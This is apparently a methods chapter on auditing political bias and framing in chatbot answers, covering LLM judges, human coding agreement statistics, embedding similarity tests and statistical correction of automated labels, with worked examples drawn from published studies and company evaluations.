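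An LLM judge is more flexible than a stance classifier, because the researcher can describe the property in ordinary words. The prompt contains a rubric (the written criteria), the answer and the permitted labels. In single-answer judging, the model rates one answer at a time. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used a scale from 1 ("only pro") through 3 (neutral or ambivalent) to 5 ("only con"), with a separate label for refusals. "Capitalism is good but has risks" would get a 2.

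In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and picks the one with more of some property, or calls them equal. This works well for differences that are hard to rate on a scale. For example, when asked which of two neutral answers gives more space to the costs of a minimum wage, a good judge will pick D over its reverse.

The order of the two answers can affect the judge's choice. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 60 percent of pairs that don't really differ. If model 1's answers always come first, model 1 wins 60 to 40 because of the order alone. Running every pair in both orders brings the totals back to 50 to 50. A stricter rule is to count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and treat everything else as a tie.

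### IssueBench in English and Chinese

IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2025, tests models with realistic writing requests. Its templates, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", are neutral. Lim and Röttger adapted it for 60 issues in the news, 30 about the United States and 30 about China. They combined 100 templates with three framings of each issue and two languages, which gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

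The judge was chosen by comparing six candidates with human labels on 500 answers. Two people labeled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.77 for English and 0.76 for Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human labels, with a macro F1 of 0.81. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Only 1 or 2 percent of answers were refusals, so the sample probably contained fewer than ten, and the judge's accuracy on them is very uncertain.

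The table summarises the labels as the share of favourable answers (1 and 2) minus the share of critical answers (4 and 5), in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
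| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. On US issues, switching to Chinese made the two American models more favourable and the two Chinese models more critical. A single distance between the English and Chinese answers would not show the direction of these shifts. Lim and Röttger also report such a distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of labels have the same proportions. By that measure, language mattered slightly more on average than where the model came from (0.066 against 0.056), but they could still use the labels to see which way each shift went.

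The judge, Gemini, was about equally accurate in the two languages, with macro F1 of 0.81 and 0.80, so its errors are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's 41-point swing. Gemini wasn't among the models tested, so it never graded its own answers.

The scale's neutral label doesn't show which considerations an answer emphasised, which is a drawback for studying framing. Between 43 and 67 percent of answers received that label, depending on the model, language and set of issues.

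### When the question is loaded

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used stance scores to test whether the framing of a question changes the side a model takes. They asked ten models matched questions on ten topics, covering the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others differed in their premises. For example, a question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services or with immigrants' contribution to economic growth.

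Models answered on a five-point multiple-choice scale or in free text. Three LLM judges scored each free-text answer on the same scale, and the researchers took the median. Averaged over both formats, stance differed between the two versions of a question by 0.74 points when the terms changed and by 1.14 points when the premises changed. In each case, it moved towards the side the wording favoured.

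An answer to a question about "illegal immigrants" will often repeat the phrase, and a judge might treat the phrase itself as a sign of stance, which would exaggerate the effect in free text. This can't be the whole explanation, because contested terms had a larger effect for nine of the ten models in the multiple-choice answers, which involved no judge. The larger effect of premises in free text is harder to interpret. If a question mentions pressure on public services, a judge may score an answer that discusses it as more restrictive, even if the answer recommends the same policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their scores may reflect engagement with the premise as well as a change of position.

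### Reasons as well as sides

Answers A and B both get the label "for", so a researcher must also label their reasons to tell them apart. *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines* (Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues, 2026) labels both stances and reasons for 544 questions, such as whether free university education benefits a state's economy. It compares small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with up to 100 pages each from Google and Bing.

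For every question they computed a stance score for each source:

score = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + neutral + opposing)

With 60 supporting, 30 neutral and 10 opposing pages, the score is 0.5. Across questions, the two chatbots' scores correlated at about 0.75 with each other but at only 0.34 to 0.47 with the search engines' scores.

They then labelled each justification as epistemic (based on facts), practical (based on consequences) or moral (based on values). A justification could have more than one label. A is moral, while B is practical and perhaps epistemic. The chatbots' justifications were overwhelmingly epistemic, and the web pages used a broader mix of the three types.

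The method may account for part of both gaps. ChatGPT and Gemini labelled their own stances and added a brief explanation, whereas a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the web pages and extracted a quotation from each. A short explanation has less room for an emotional or moral appeal than an essay does. The researchers checked Llama's labels only by occasionally reviewing random samples, and they report no accuracy figure.

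The instructions for labelling web pages also show how a stance label discards emphasis. The judge must "focus on what the author personally concludes in the end", so a page with nine paragraphs on the costs of free tuition and one sentence in favour of it counts as support.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have both published automated tests of political bias that go beyond stance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions of each of 100 topics running from strongly liberal wording to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

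- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing without good reason

The coverage fault comes closest to emphasis and omission, and OpenAI lists it among the three most common forms of bias it found. The overall bias scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

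OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standards, then used them both to develop the rubric and to check the grader. This check can show whether the grader applies OpenAI's standards, but not whether people with different politics would accept them. OpenAI does not report how often the grader agrees with human raters, and it published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

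OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one response in 500 answered a politically slanted question, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 5 percent of those answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, judges whether the tested model helped both sides equally well. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and "similarly helpful", and a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The grader separately rates each answer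 from 1 to 5 for how much it acknowledges opposing views. The description doesn't specify whether the grader saw each pair in both orders.

Even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The Claude models had standing instructions to be politically neutral, given in a system prompt before the conversation, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

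The test measures how fairly a model treats opposing requests. A model could write equally good essays for and against a minimum wage and still spend two thirds of its answer to a neutral question on the policy's costs.

As a check, Anthropic compared graders on a subsample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

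kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for these two graders. If that kappa covers the same judgments as the 92 percent agreement rate, chance would have produced about 82 percent agreement, since (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) is about 0.55. Neither figure measures how often the grader agreed with people, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

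Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a better-argued essay, while Claude failed such pairs. Both graders used the same rubric, so even detailed criteria allowed different interpretations of equal treatment.

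Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader outside review involving three organizations. The measure no longer separates models well because so many score within a few points of the maximum. The rating for opposing views can vary more, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 acknowledged them substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces no successor to the company's test and refers readers to the 2025 evaluation.

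### How judges go wrong

Judges often agree on which of two texts leans further but disagree on what counts as neutral. For example, the four language models that rated encyclopedia articles on politicians differed widely in how many they rated neutral, but all four rated Grokipedia further from neutral than Wikipedia.

Such a disagreement affects some results much more than others. Suppose a model's answers average 3.4 under one wording of a question and 2.8 under the other, on a scale where 3 is neutral. The change in wording moves the average by 0.6, from one side of neutral to the other. A judge that scores every answer half a point higher would give averages of 3.9 and 3.3. The difference is still 0.6, but the model now appears to take the same side under both wordings.

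Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When they used each of their three judges alone, the estimated effects differed from the panel's by 0.09 points on average. But for the seven models with openly available weights, the share of free-text pairs in which new terms reversed a model's side was 9.8 percent by the panel's scores and ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent by a single judge's. An audit's estimate of how far apart two models are is therefore more reliable than its count of biased answers.

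They also had members of their own team rate 200 answers. The human consensus had a correlation of 0.85 with the panel and fell on the same side of the scale 80.5 percent of the time. All 200 answers came from the open-weight models. Pairs of judges chose the same side 70 to 78 percent of the time for those models' answers, but only 40 to 58 percent of the time for answers from three commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The human check therefore left out the answers on which the judges disagreed most, perhaps because those answers were more balanced and so harder to place.

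A judge may also have a political leaning. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. If a judge has the same slant, it may score a mildly left-leaning answer as neutral. Adding judges that lean the same way won't reveal the problem, but human raters from both parties might. Perceptions of bias are an imperfect standard too, but they are a reason to doubt that a near-zero bias score from a company's own grader proves that its model is unbiased.

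Political labels in the prompt could also shift a judge's ratings. In another part of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative before asking a survey question. The answers differed by 1.47 points for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Command A, both of which served as judges elsewhere in the study. This is only indirect evidence, because answering a survey isn't the same as rating someone else's text. It still seems wise to hide from the judge which model wrote an answer and to rerun a sample with the names or party labels swapped.

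Hiding models' names from a judge won't fully prevent it from favouring its own model family, since it may still give higher scores to a familiar style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which is mildly reassuring. A better test uses graders from two families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Claude Opus 4.1 six points above GPT-5. If GPT-5 as grader had put Opus only two points ahead (an invented figure), the four-point discrepancy would suggest that at least one grader favoured its own family, though not which one. Anthropic's correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' scores can't rule out such bias, because a correlation can stay high while each grader adds a few points to its own family's models.

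A judge may also score well on test labels while relying on the wrong cues. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared experts' left, centre and right labels for 1,265 news articles with labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Fine-tuning on expert labels raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.50 to 0.72, the best result. Chatterjee then estimated how much an article's sentiment towards a group of topics affected its label, adjusting for which topics it covered.

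Three groups of topics significantly affected the fine-tuned model's labels, but none significantly affected the experts' or Llama's. Positive sentiment about social issues such as immigration and abortion moved the fine-tuned model's labels to the left, and positive sentiment about the Trump presidency moved them to the right. Chatterjee interprets this to mean that the model had learned a shortcut that experts don't use. If so, the model would score a chatbot as more left-wing for describing immigrants warmly, whatever policy the chatbot supported.

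The evidence for the shortcut is weak, though. The largest effect was 0.023 of a step between categories for each unit of sentiment. Four of the 36 tests (four kinds of label for each of nine topic groups) were significant, and about two would be expected by chance. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores, so errors in those scores could have affected the estimates.

Negated questions can also cause confusion. Chowdhury and colleagues asked each question in a negated form, such as whether free university education is *not* beneficial. ChatGPT's usual answer should have changed from "support" to "oppose", but it remained "support" on more than a third of the questions from one of their two collections. They regard this as a failure to handle negation, but "support" may have referred to free education rather than to the negated claim. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by giving the judge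 one fixed statement as the target, however the original question was phrased.

### A rubric for the minimum-wage answers

A rubric for framing needs more than a stance item. The one below also covers the main ground an answer argues from, whose interests it treats as decisive, how much space it gives each side, and how it treats the opposing side. The ratings are those a careful reader would probably give.

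| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on raising the minimum wage (1 = only pro, 5 = only con) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Main ground | Fairness | Productivity | Fairness | Costs |
| Whose interests decide | Shop workers | Local firms | Shop owners | None singled out |
| Share of words on costs | None | None | None | Two thirds |
| Gives the other side's case | No | No | No | Yes |

The ratings show how any two answers differ, whereas a cosine would combine those differences with differences in wording, and would probably put A and C closest together. A stance label alone would not distinguish D from another model's answer that reversed its proportions. Both would have a stance of 3, but the main ground would change from costs to benefits for workers, and the share of words on costs would fall from two thirds to one third.

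A judge needs a checklist of considerations to detect omissions. For this question, the list might include workers' rent, prices, hours, jobs for young people and the city's own wage bill. The judge would mark which of these each answer mentions, so a version of D without the point about young people would differ from D in one entry. The judge can't report that an answer omits something if it isn't on the list, so people with different politics should help write the list.

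Asking the judge to quote the words behind each rating makes errors easier to find. Each item still needs its own check against human labels, because a judge that is reliable on stance may be poor at identifying grounds. Some items, such as the number of words about costs, hardly need a judge, because a program can count the words once someone has marked the relevant sentences.

### Cost, repeatability and screening

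Comparing answers on a large scale takes much less computation with embeddings than with a language model as judge. If ten models each answer 1,000 questions, a researcher needs 10,000 embeddings, after which all 45,000 comparisons between two models' answers to the same question take only arithmetic. Single-answer judging needs 10,000 calls to a language model, each including the rubric. Pairwise judging needs 45,000 calls, or 90,000 with both orders, and a panel of three judges triples that. Scoring each answer once and comparing the scores avoids most of the pairwise calls, though it may miss differences that show up only when the judge sees two answers together.

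Embeddings are also more repeatable, since the same encoder gives the same text nearly the same vector every time, while a language model's output can vary between runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely next word, which removes most of this variation. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used this setting with 43 models that chose between fixed options, such as voting for or against a bill. The median agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance, was above 0.95. Judging a long answer against several criteria is harder, so researchers should measure repeatability on their own task by submitting the same answers twice. They can separately collect several answers to each prompt to measure how much the chatbots themselves vary.

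Neither method is fully transparent. Readers can inspect a language model judge's rubric and dispute its ratings, but they can't see why it gave them, and a company may change or withdraw the model. An open encoder will still give the same scores years later, but it gives no reasons for them. If researchers save the answers, the prompts and the judge's exact version, others can at least rerate the same texts.

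Embeddings remain a good choice for sorting texts by subject. Lim and Röttger used all-mpnet-base-v2, which did badly on hard triplets, to group their 13,374 news articles before choosing issues by hand. In an audit, the same method can group answers by subtopic or identify near-identical refusals, which saves the cost of running a judge on each one.

Cosine similarity can also help researchers decide which pairs to examine first, as long as they don't assume the rest are equivalent. Of the 45,000 pairs, a judge or a human coder might read the 5,000 least similar and a random 1,000 of the remaining 40,000. If 100 of those 1,000 differed in framing, about 4,000 of the 40,000 probably would too.

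## Human coders: how to check a similarity measure

People can read a sample of answer pairs, as in the screening example, but this helps only if they can agree on what counts as a difference in framing. Scholars who study newspapers and speeches use a procedure called content analysis to reach such agreement. Researchers who compare chatbots can use it to test whether a similarity score reflects differences in framing at all.

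### How coders label frames

Content analysis starts with a codebook, written instructions that define each label and explain how to handle unclear cases. Coders practise on some texts, discuss the ones they disagree on and revise the codebook. They then label more texts independently, and the researchers report how closely the labels match.

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, two of the researchers read 100 articles about the mpox epidemic and drew up seven frames, such as "Public health failure" and "Human-interest stories", describing each in terms of Entman's four elements. They then marked which frames appeared in each of 100 articles. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57 in the first round and 0.84 after they discussed their differences and coded again. Agreement on "Global relations", the hardest frame, rose from 0.39 to 0.71.

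They seem to have coded the same articles in both rounds, so part of the gain may come from having already settled those cases. A new coder with only the codebook might do little better than the first-round figure. An audit would be safer if someone who took no part in the discussions used the final codebook to code new answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many projects report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but also works with more than two coders:

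alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of ten answers argues mainly from costs or mainly from benefits. They agree on eight (five "costs" and three "benefits") and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Between them they have used "costs" 12 times and "benefits" 8 times. If we draw two of those 20 labels at random, the chance that they differ is

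2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) = 0.505

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, or 0.60.

Now suppose the coders disagree on two answers as before but both label the other eight "costs". They have used "costs" 18 times and "benefits" twice, so the expected disagreement is only 0.189 and alpha is −0.06. The coders agree on 80 percent of the answers in both cases, but in the second case they never both label the same answer "benefits", so we have no evidence that they can recognise that frame. Rare frames often cause this problem, so a sample for checking agreement should include enough examples of each frame.

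According to *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), Krippendorff regards an alpha above 0.8 as satisfactory and one below 0.67 as poor. Many published projects on political text have an alpha below 0.67.

### How far people agree

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how well people agree when they have only written instructions. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, coded 100 texts from each of 14 published studies without discussing difficult cases. Their alpha was above 0.67 on only three of the 14 tasks. On one task they agreed on 90 percent of the texts, but alpha was 0.37 because one label was rare.

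Other projects used crowd workers or experienced coders. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) asked crowd workers whether statements from news articles agree that global warming is a serious concern. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for several kinds of bias. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), researchers marked individual biased words.

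| Source | What coders judged | Agreement (alpha unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Negative campaigning | 0.87 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Moral rhetoric | 0.46 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 |
| *Computational frame analysis revisited* | Seven mpox frames | 0.57, then 0.84 (kappa) |
| Luo and colleagues | Stance on global warming | 0.54 to 0.64 |
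| Wessel and colleagues | Political bias | 0.56 |
| Wessel and colleagues | Linguistic bias | 0.17 |
| *Visual Indicators* | Biased words, two most experienced coders | 0.61 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the texts, scales and training differed. But they suggest that an alpha of 0.6 on framing would be fairly ordinary, and that coders don't always agree more on stance than on framing. Lim and Röttger's coders reached 0.77 on the stance of chatbot answers, well above Luo and colleagues' crowd workers.

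A clearer codebook can make coders agree much more. On one task about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote fuller definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. A definition can also change the ratings themselves. Wessel and colleagues gave different participants different definitions of linguistic bias. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating of the same 300 articles was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Language models were mostly more sensitive to the definition than people were. Changing the definition of political bias moved people's average rating by at most 0.19 points and GPT-4o's by up to 0.76.

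Disagreement among coders also limits how closely any measure can match their ratings. If coders' errors are random, even a perfect measure's correlation with their ratings cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, the limit is 0.77 for one coder's ratings. Averaging three coders' ratings raises the reliability to 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or 0.82, and the limit to 0.90. A measure that correlates at 0.7 with one coder may therefore be close to the limit. Researchers should always report how well coders agree with each other alongside how well the measure agrees with them.

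### Language models as coders

Recent models agree with people about as well as people with the same written instructions agree with one another. In Nakamura and colleagues' seven more reliable tasks, the average alpha was 0.61 among the three human coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between coders and models, excluding the oldest of the 13 models. In the seven less reliable tasks, it was 0.28 among coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between coders and models. Models also matched coders less often on texts that the coders labeled differently. In the more reliable tasks, models matched a coder's label 89 percent of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other and 66 percent when those two disagreed.

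*Computational frame analysis revisited* seems to contradict this, because its human coders did better than every model. But its best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a kappa of 0.63 against one coder's final labels, slightly higher than the 0.57 the two coders reached before they discussed anything. Models may match people who have only a codebook and fall short of people who have also discussed the hard cases. The test also predates GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Nakamura and colleagues included.

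These results make it reasonable to use several models to find the answers people are likely to dispute, and to have coders spend their time on those. They are a weaker reason to drop the coders altogether. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of how French headlines portray two political parties, used models as its main coders and people to audit them. The researchers warn that models trained on French text may have absorbed the press bias the study was meant to detect.

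### Coders' own politics

Human coders have biases too. Luo and colleagues collected eight judgments of each statement, enough to compare coders from different parties. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other coders to label a typical statement as agreeing that global warming is a serious concern. The researchers expected this direction, since a sceptic may find a mild statement alarmist. Wessel and colleagues found an even smaller effect of coders' political orientation on bias ratings, within 0.10 points on the six-point scale after they accounted for the definitions.

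van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, ran an experiment in the Netherlands and repeated it in the United States. They found that coders' ideology and political knowledge can affect how they label a stance. More knowledgeable coders were more likely to infer a position from a sentence that didn't state one. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who follows politics may correctly recognise what a vague sentence implies. An audit needs to decide whether it is measuring what the text states or what an informed reader would take from it.

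Knowing who wrote a text can have a much larger effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers describe a 2018 experiment in which ten people coded 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with a party's name inserted at random. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points compared with naming no party. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made negative labels more likely, while the two centrist parties' names had no significant effect. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to four language models, naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by about 46 points.

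A coder who knows that an answer came from Grok or Claude might be influenced in the same way. Researchers should hide the models' names and remove phrases that identify the models. They should also recruit coders from different political camps and report agreement within and between the camps. If alpha were 0.7 within each camp but 0.4 between them (invented figures), the two camps would be interpreting the same frame differently.

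Such a mixed panel can still agree. In the study Harrison describes, Democrats and Republicans agreed about the slant they perceived in nearly all of the 24 models, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The study included 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans. But people can more easily agree on a model's average slant than on the frame of a single answer.

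### A test set that separates frame from wording

With reliable coders, researchers can build a test of the similarity score. Every pair should be two answers to the same question, with the same stance and about the same length. Some pairs share a frame and others don't, and each group includes pairs that share most of their wording and pairs that share little. This is Frias's four-variant design with frame in place of stance.

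Answer A to the minimum-wage question can be the original: "Yes. The city should raise the minimum wage, because that is only fair to the people who work in its shops." The four variants below all support the increase and, like A, have 21 words each.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same frame (fairness to workers) | Yes. The city should raise its minimum wage, because that is simply fair to the people who work in the shops. | Yes. Retail staff deserve a just reward for their labour, which is why councillors ought to lift the legal pay floor. |
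| Different frame (good for business) | Yes. The city should raise the minimum wage, because that is only good business for the people who own its shops. | Yes. Better-paid employees stay longer and sell more goods, which helps profits, so councillors ought to lift the legal pay floor. |

The researchers compute the cosine between A and each variant, repeat this for many originals and average the results. Suppose the averages are 0.97 and 0.85 in the top row and 0.94 and 0.81 in the bottom row (invented figures). Changing the frame lowers the score by 0.035 on average, and changing the wording lowers it by 0.125. The score responds to framing, but more than three times as strongly to wording. The reframed near-copy also scores closer to A (0.94) than the faithful paraphrase does (0.85).

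A language model can draft the variants, but coders who don't know which cell a text belongs to should confirm its frame and stance. Dropping every text they dispute would leave only clear-cut cases and make the test too easy, so the researchers should report results with and without the disputed texts. They should also test the measure on real pairs of answers from the audit, because different chatbots' answers are seldom near-copies.

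Balanced answers need their own pairs, because a score might easily distinguish fairness from profit but miss a change of emphasis. For answer D, which spends two thirds of its words on costs, one variant could reverse the proportions and another could keep them but reword every sentence.

### Repeated answers, paraphrases and languages

A chatbot rarely answers a question the same way twice, so two answers from one model will usually have a cosine below 1. Researchers can measure this variation by asking each model the same question several times. Ten answers from each of two models give 45 pairs within each model and 100 pairs between them. If the average cosine is 0.93 within model 1, 0.91 within model 2 and 0.90 between the two, then the average distance (1 minus the cosine) is 0.08 within a model and 0.10 between models. Only the extra 0.02 could reflect a difference between the models.

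That 0.02 may still come from style. To check, the researchers can have model 2 rewrite model 1's answers in its own words, keeping every point in the same order and proportion, and have coders confirm that the framing hasn't changed. They then compare each rewrite with model 1's *other* answers. If the average cosine is again 0.90, style alone could explain the whole gap. If it is 0.93, the rewrites are as close to model 1's answers as those answers usually are to each other, and the gap probably comes from content. The check is imperfect because a model may write a little differently when it paraphrases.

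Each language needs its own coders, agreement figures, test pairs and noise floor. An encoder that detects a change of frame in English may miss it in Chinese, and the same codebook may not work in both languages. Comparing English answers with Chinese ones also requires a baseline from careful translations of the same answers, because language alone can move embeddings apart, as Fan and colleagues found with Swiss court decisions. If answers and their translations have an average cosine of 0.85, then a cosine of 0.84 between a model's English and Chinese answers is little evidence of different framing.

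### An invented example with 200 pairs

A similarity score can agree well with human ratings overall and still be almost useless for comparing two answers to the same question. In the invented example below, coders rate 200 pairs of answers on how much framing each pair shares, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

| Pairs | Number | Human rating | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer on the minimum wage, one on immigration | 100 | 1 | 0.30 |
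| Both on the minimum wage, different frames | 50 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Both on the minimum wage, same frame | 50 | 5 | 0.81 |

Within each row, individual cosines vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and for simplicity all the human ratings are the same. Across all 200 pairs, the correlation between cosine and human rating is 0.89, which looks like strong agreement. Among the 100 pairs on the minimum wage, it is only 0.10. Nearly all of the overall agreement comes from the difference in topic between the minimum wage and immigration.

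We can also test how well the score separates same-frame from different-frame minimum-wage pairs. About 27 of the 50 same-frame pairs score above a cutoff of 0.805, but so do about 23 of the 50 different-frame pairs. These counts depend on the cutoff, so the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of same-frame pairs above the cutoff against the share of different-frame pairs, for every possible cutoff.

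The area under this curve is the AUROC that Frias used. Here it is the chance that a random same-frame pair scores higher than a random different-frame pair. For example, if two same-frame pairs score 0.84 and 0.79 and two different-frame pairs score 0.81 and 0.78, the same-frame pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the area is 0.75.

For the minimum-wage pairs in the example, the area is about 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the 100 mixed-topic pairs are added to the different-frame group, the area rises to 0.85, because the score ranks every same-frame pair above them. A chatbot audit compares answers to the same question, so the relevant figure is 0.56.

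Fifty pairs of each kind are too few to measure the area precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.44 to 0.67, and narrowing it to 0.05 on either side would take about 250 pairs of each kind. These figures assume that no answer appears in more than one pair. With several questions, researchers should compute the area for each question separately and average the results. If they pooled the pairs first, topic would affect the result again, because answers to one question may all be more alike than answers to another.

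No one seems to have published a test of this design for framing, so it is not known whether 0.56 is realistic for current encoders. Stance tests such as Frias's give some reason to expect a low figure when wording varies freely.

### Correcting automated labels with a human-coded sample

Often researchers want an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that argue mainly from costs. An automated method can label every answer and people can label a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

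estimate = average automated label − average error in the human-coded sample

Suppose an LLM judge labels 42 percent of 10,000 answers as arguing mainly from costs. People then code another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same collection. The judge gives that label to 40 percent of this sample and the coders give it to 34 percent, so the judge is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 42 percent gives a corrected estimate of 36 percent. The uncertainty in this estimate comes mostly from the answers that the judge and coders label differently, which make up 10 percent of the sample.

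| Method | Estimate | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 42% | ±1.0 points |
| Coders alone | 34% | ±4.6 points |
| Combined | 36% | ±3.2 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate is wrong. Human coders alone would need to code about 850 answers, instead of 400, to match the precision of the combined estimate.

Even a few uncorrected errors can mislead. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the automated labels were 90 percent accurate, but 95 percent confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

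Their method, design-based supervised learning, corrects the label of each text so that researchers can use the results in a regression, for example on model, language and length. It starts with a prediction *g* of the human label, based on the automated label and other information. The corrected label is

*g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*)

where *Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for coding. Suppose *g* is 0.8 for a group of answers and people code 5 percent of them, so 1/π is 20. An uncoded answer keeps the value 0.8. A coded answer gets 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8 if people find the frame and 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2 if they don't.

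Those values make no sense for a single answer, but the average over the whole group is right. If 60 percent of the answers in the group really have the frame, the coded ones average 0.6 × 4.8 − 0.4 × 15.2 = −3.2. The average over the whole group is then 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.60, which matches the true share even though the prediction was 0.8.

The method requires researchers to know π for every text and to give each one some chance of selection. They may select a larger share of low-similarity pairs for coding, but they can't code only those pairs. The sample must also cover the same models, questions and languages as the full collection. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared both methods on four collections and found that both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based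 supervised learning usually had smaller errors, but on one collection it did worse than using the expert labels alone.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, which is a strong assumption when alpha is 0.6. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) relax this assumption by having an expert relabel a random part of the human-coded sample and treating only the expert's labels as correct. The random selection can favor texts on which the coders disagreed, but it must also include some on which they agreed. In their tests, this reduced the error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the coders' labels were informative.

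Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when reasonable people can read some answers either way. If 30 of 100 answers clearly argue from costs, 50 clearly don't and 20 are ambiguous, the share that argues from costs is between 30 and 50 percent. If two models' ranges overlap, whether they differ depends on how someone codes the ambiguous answers.

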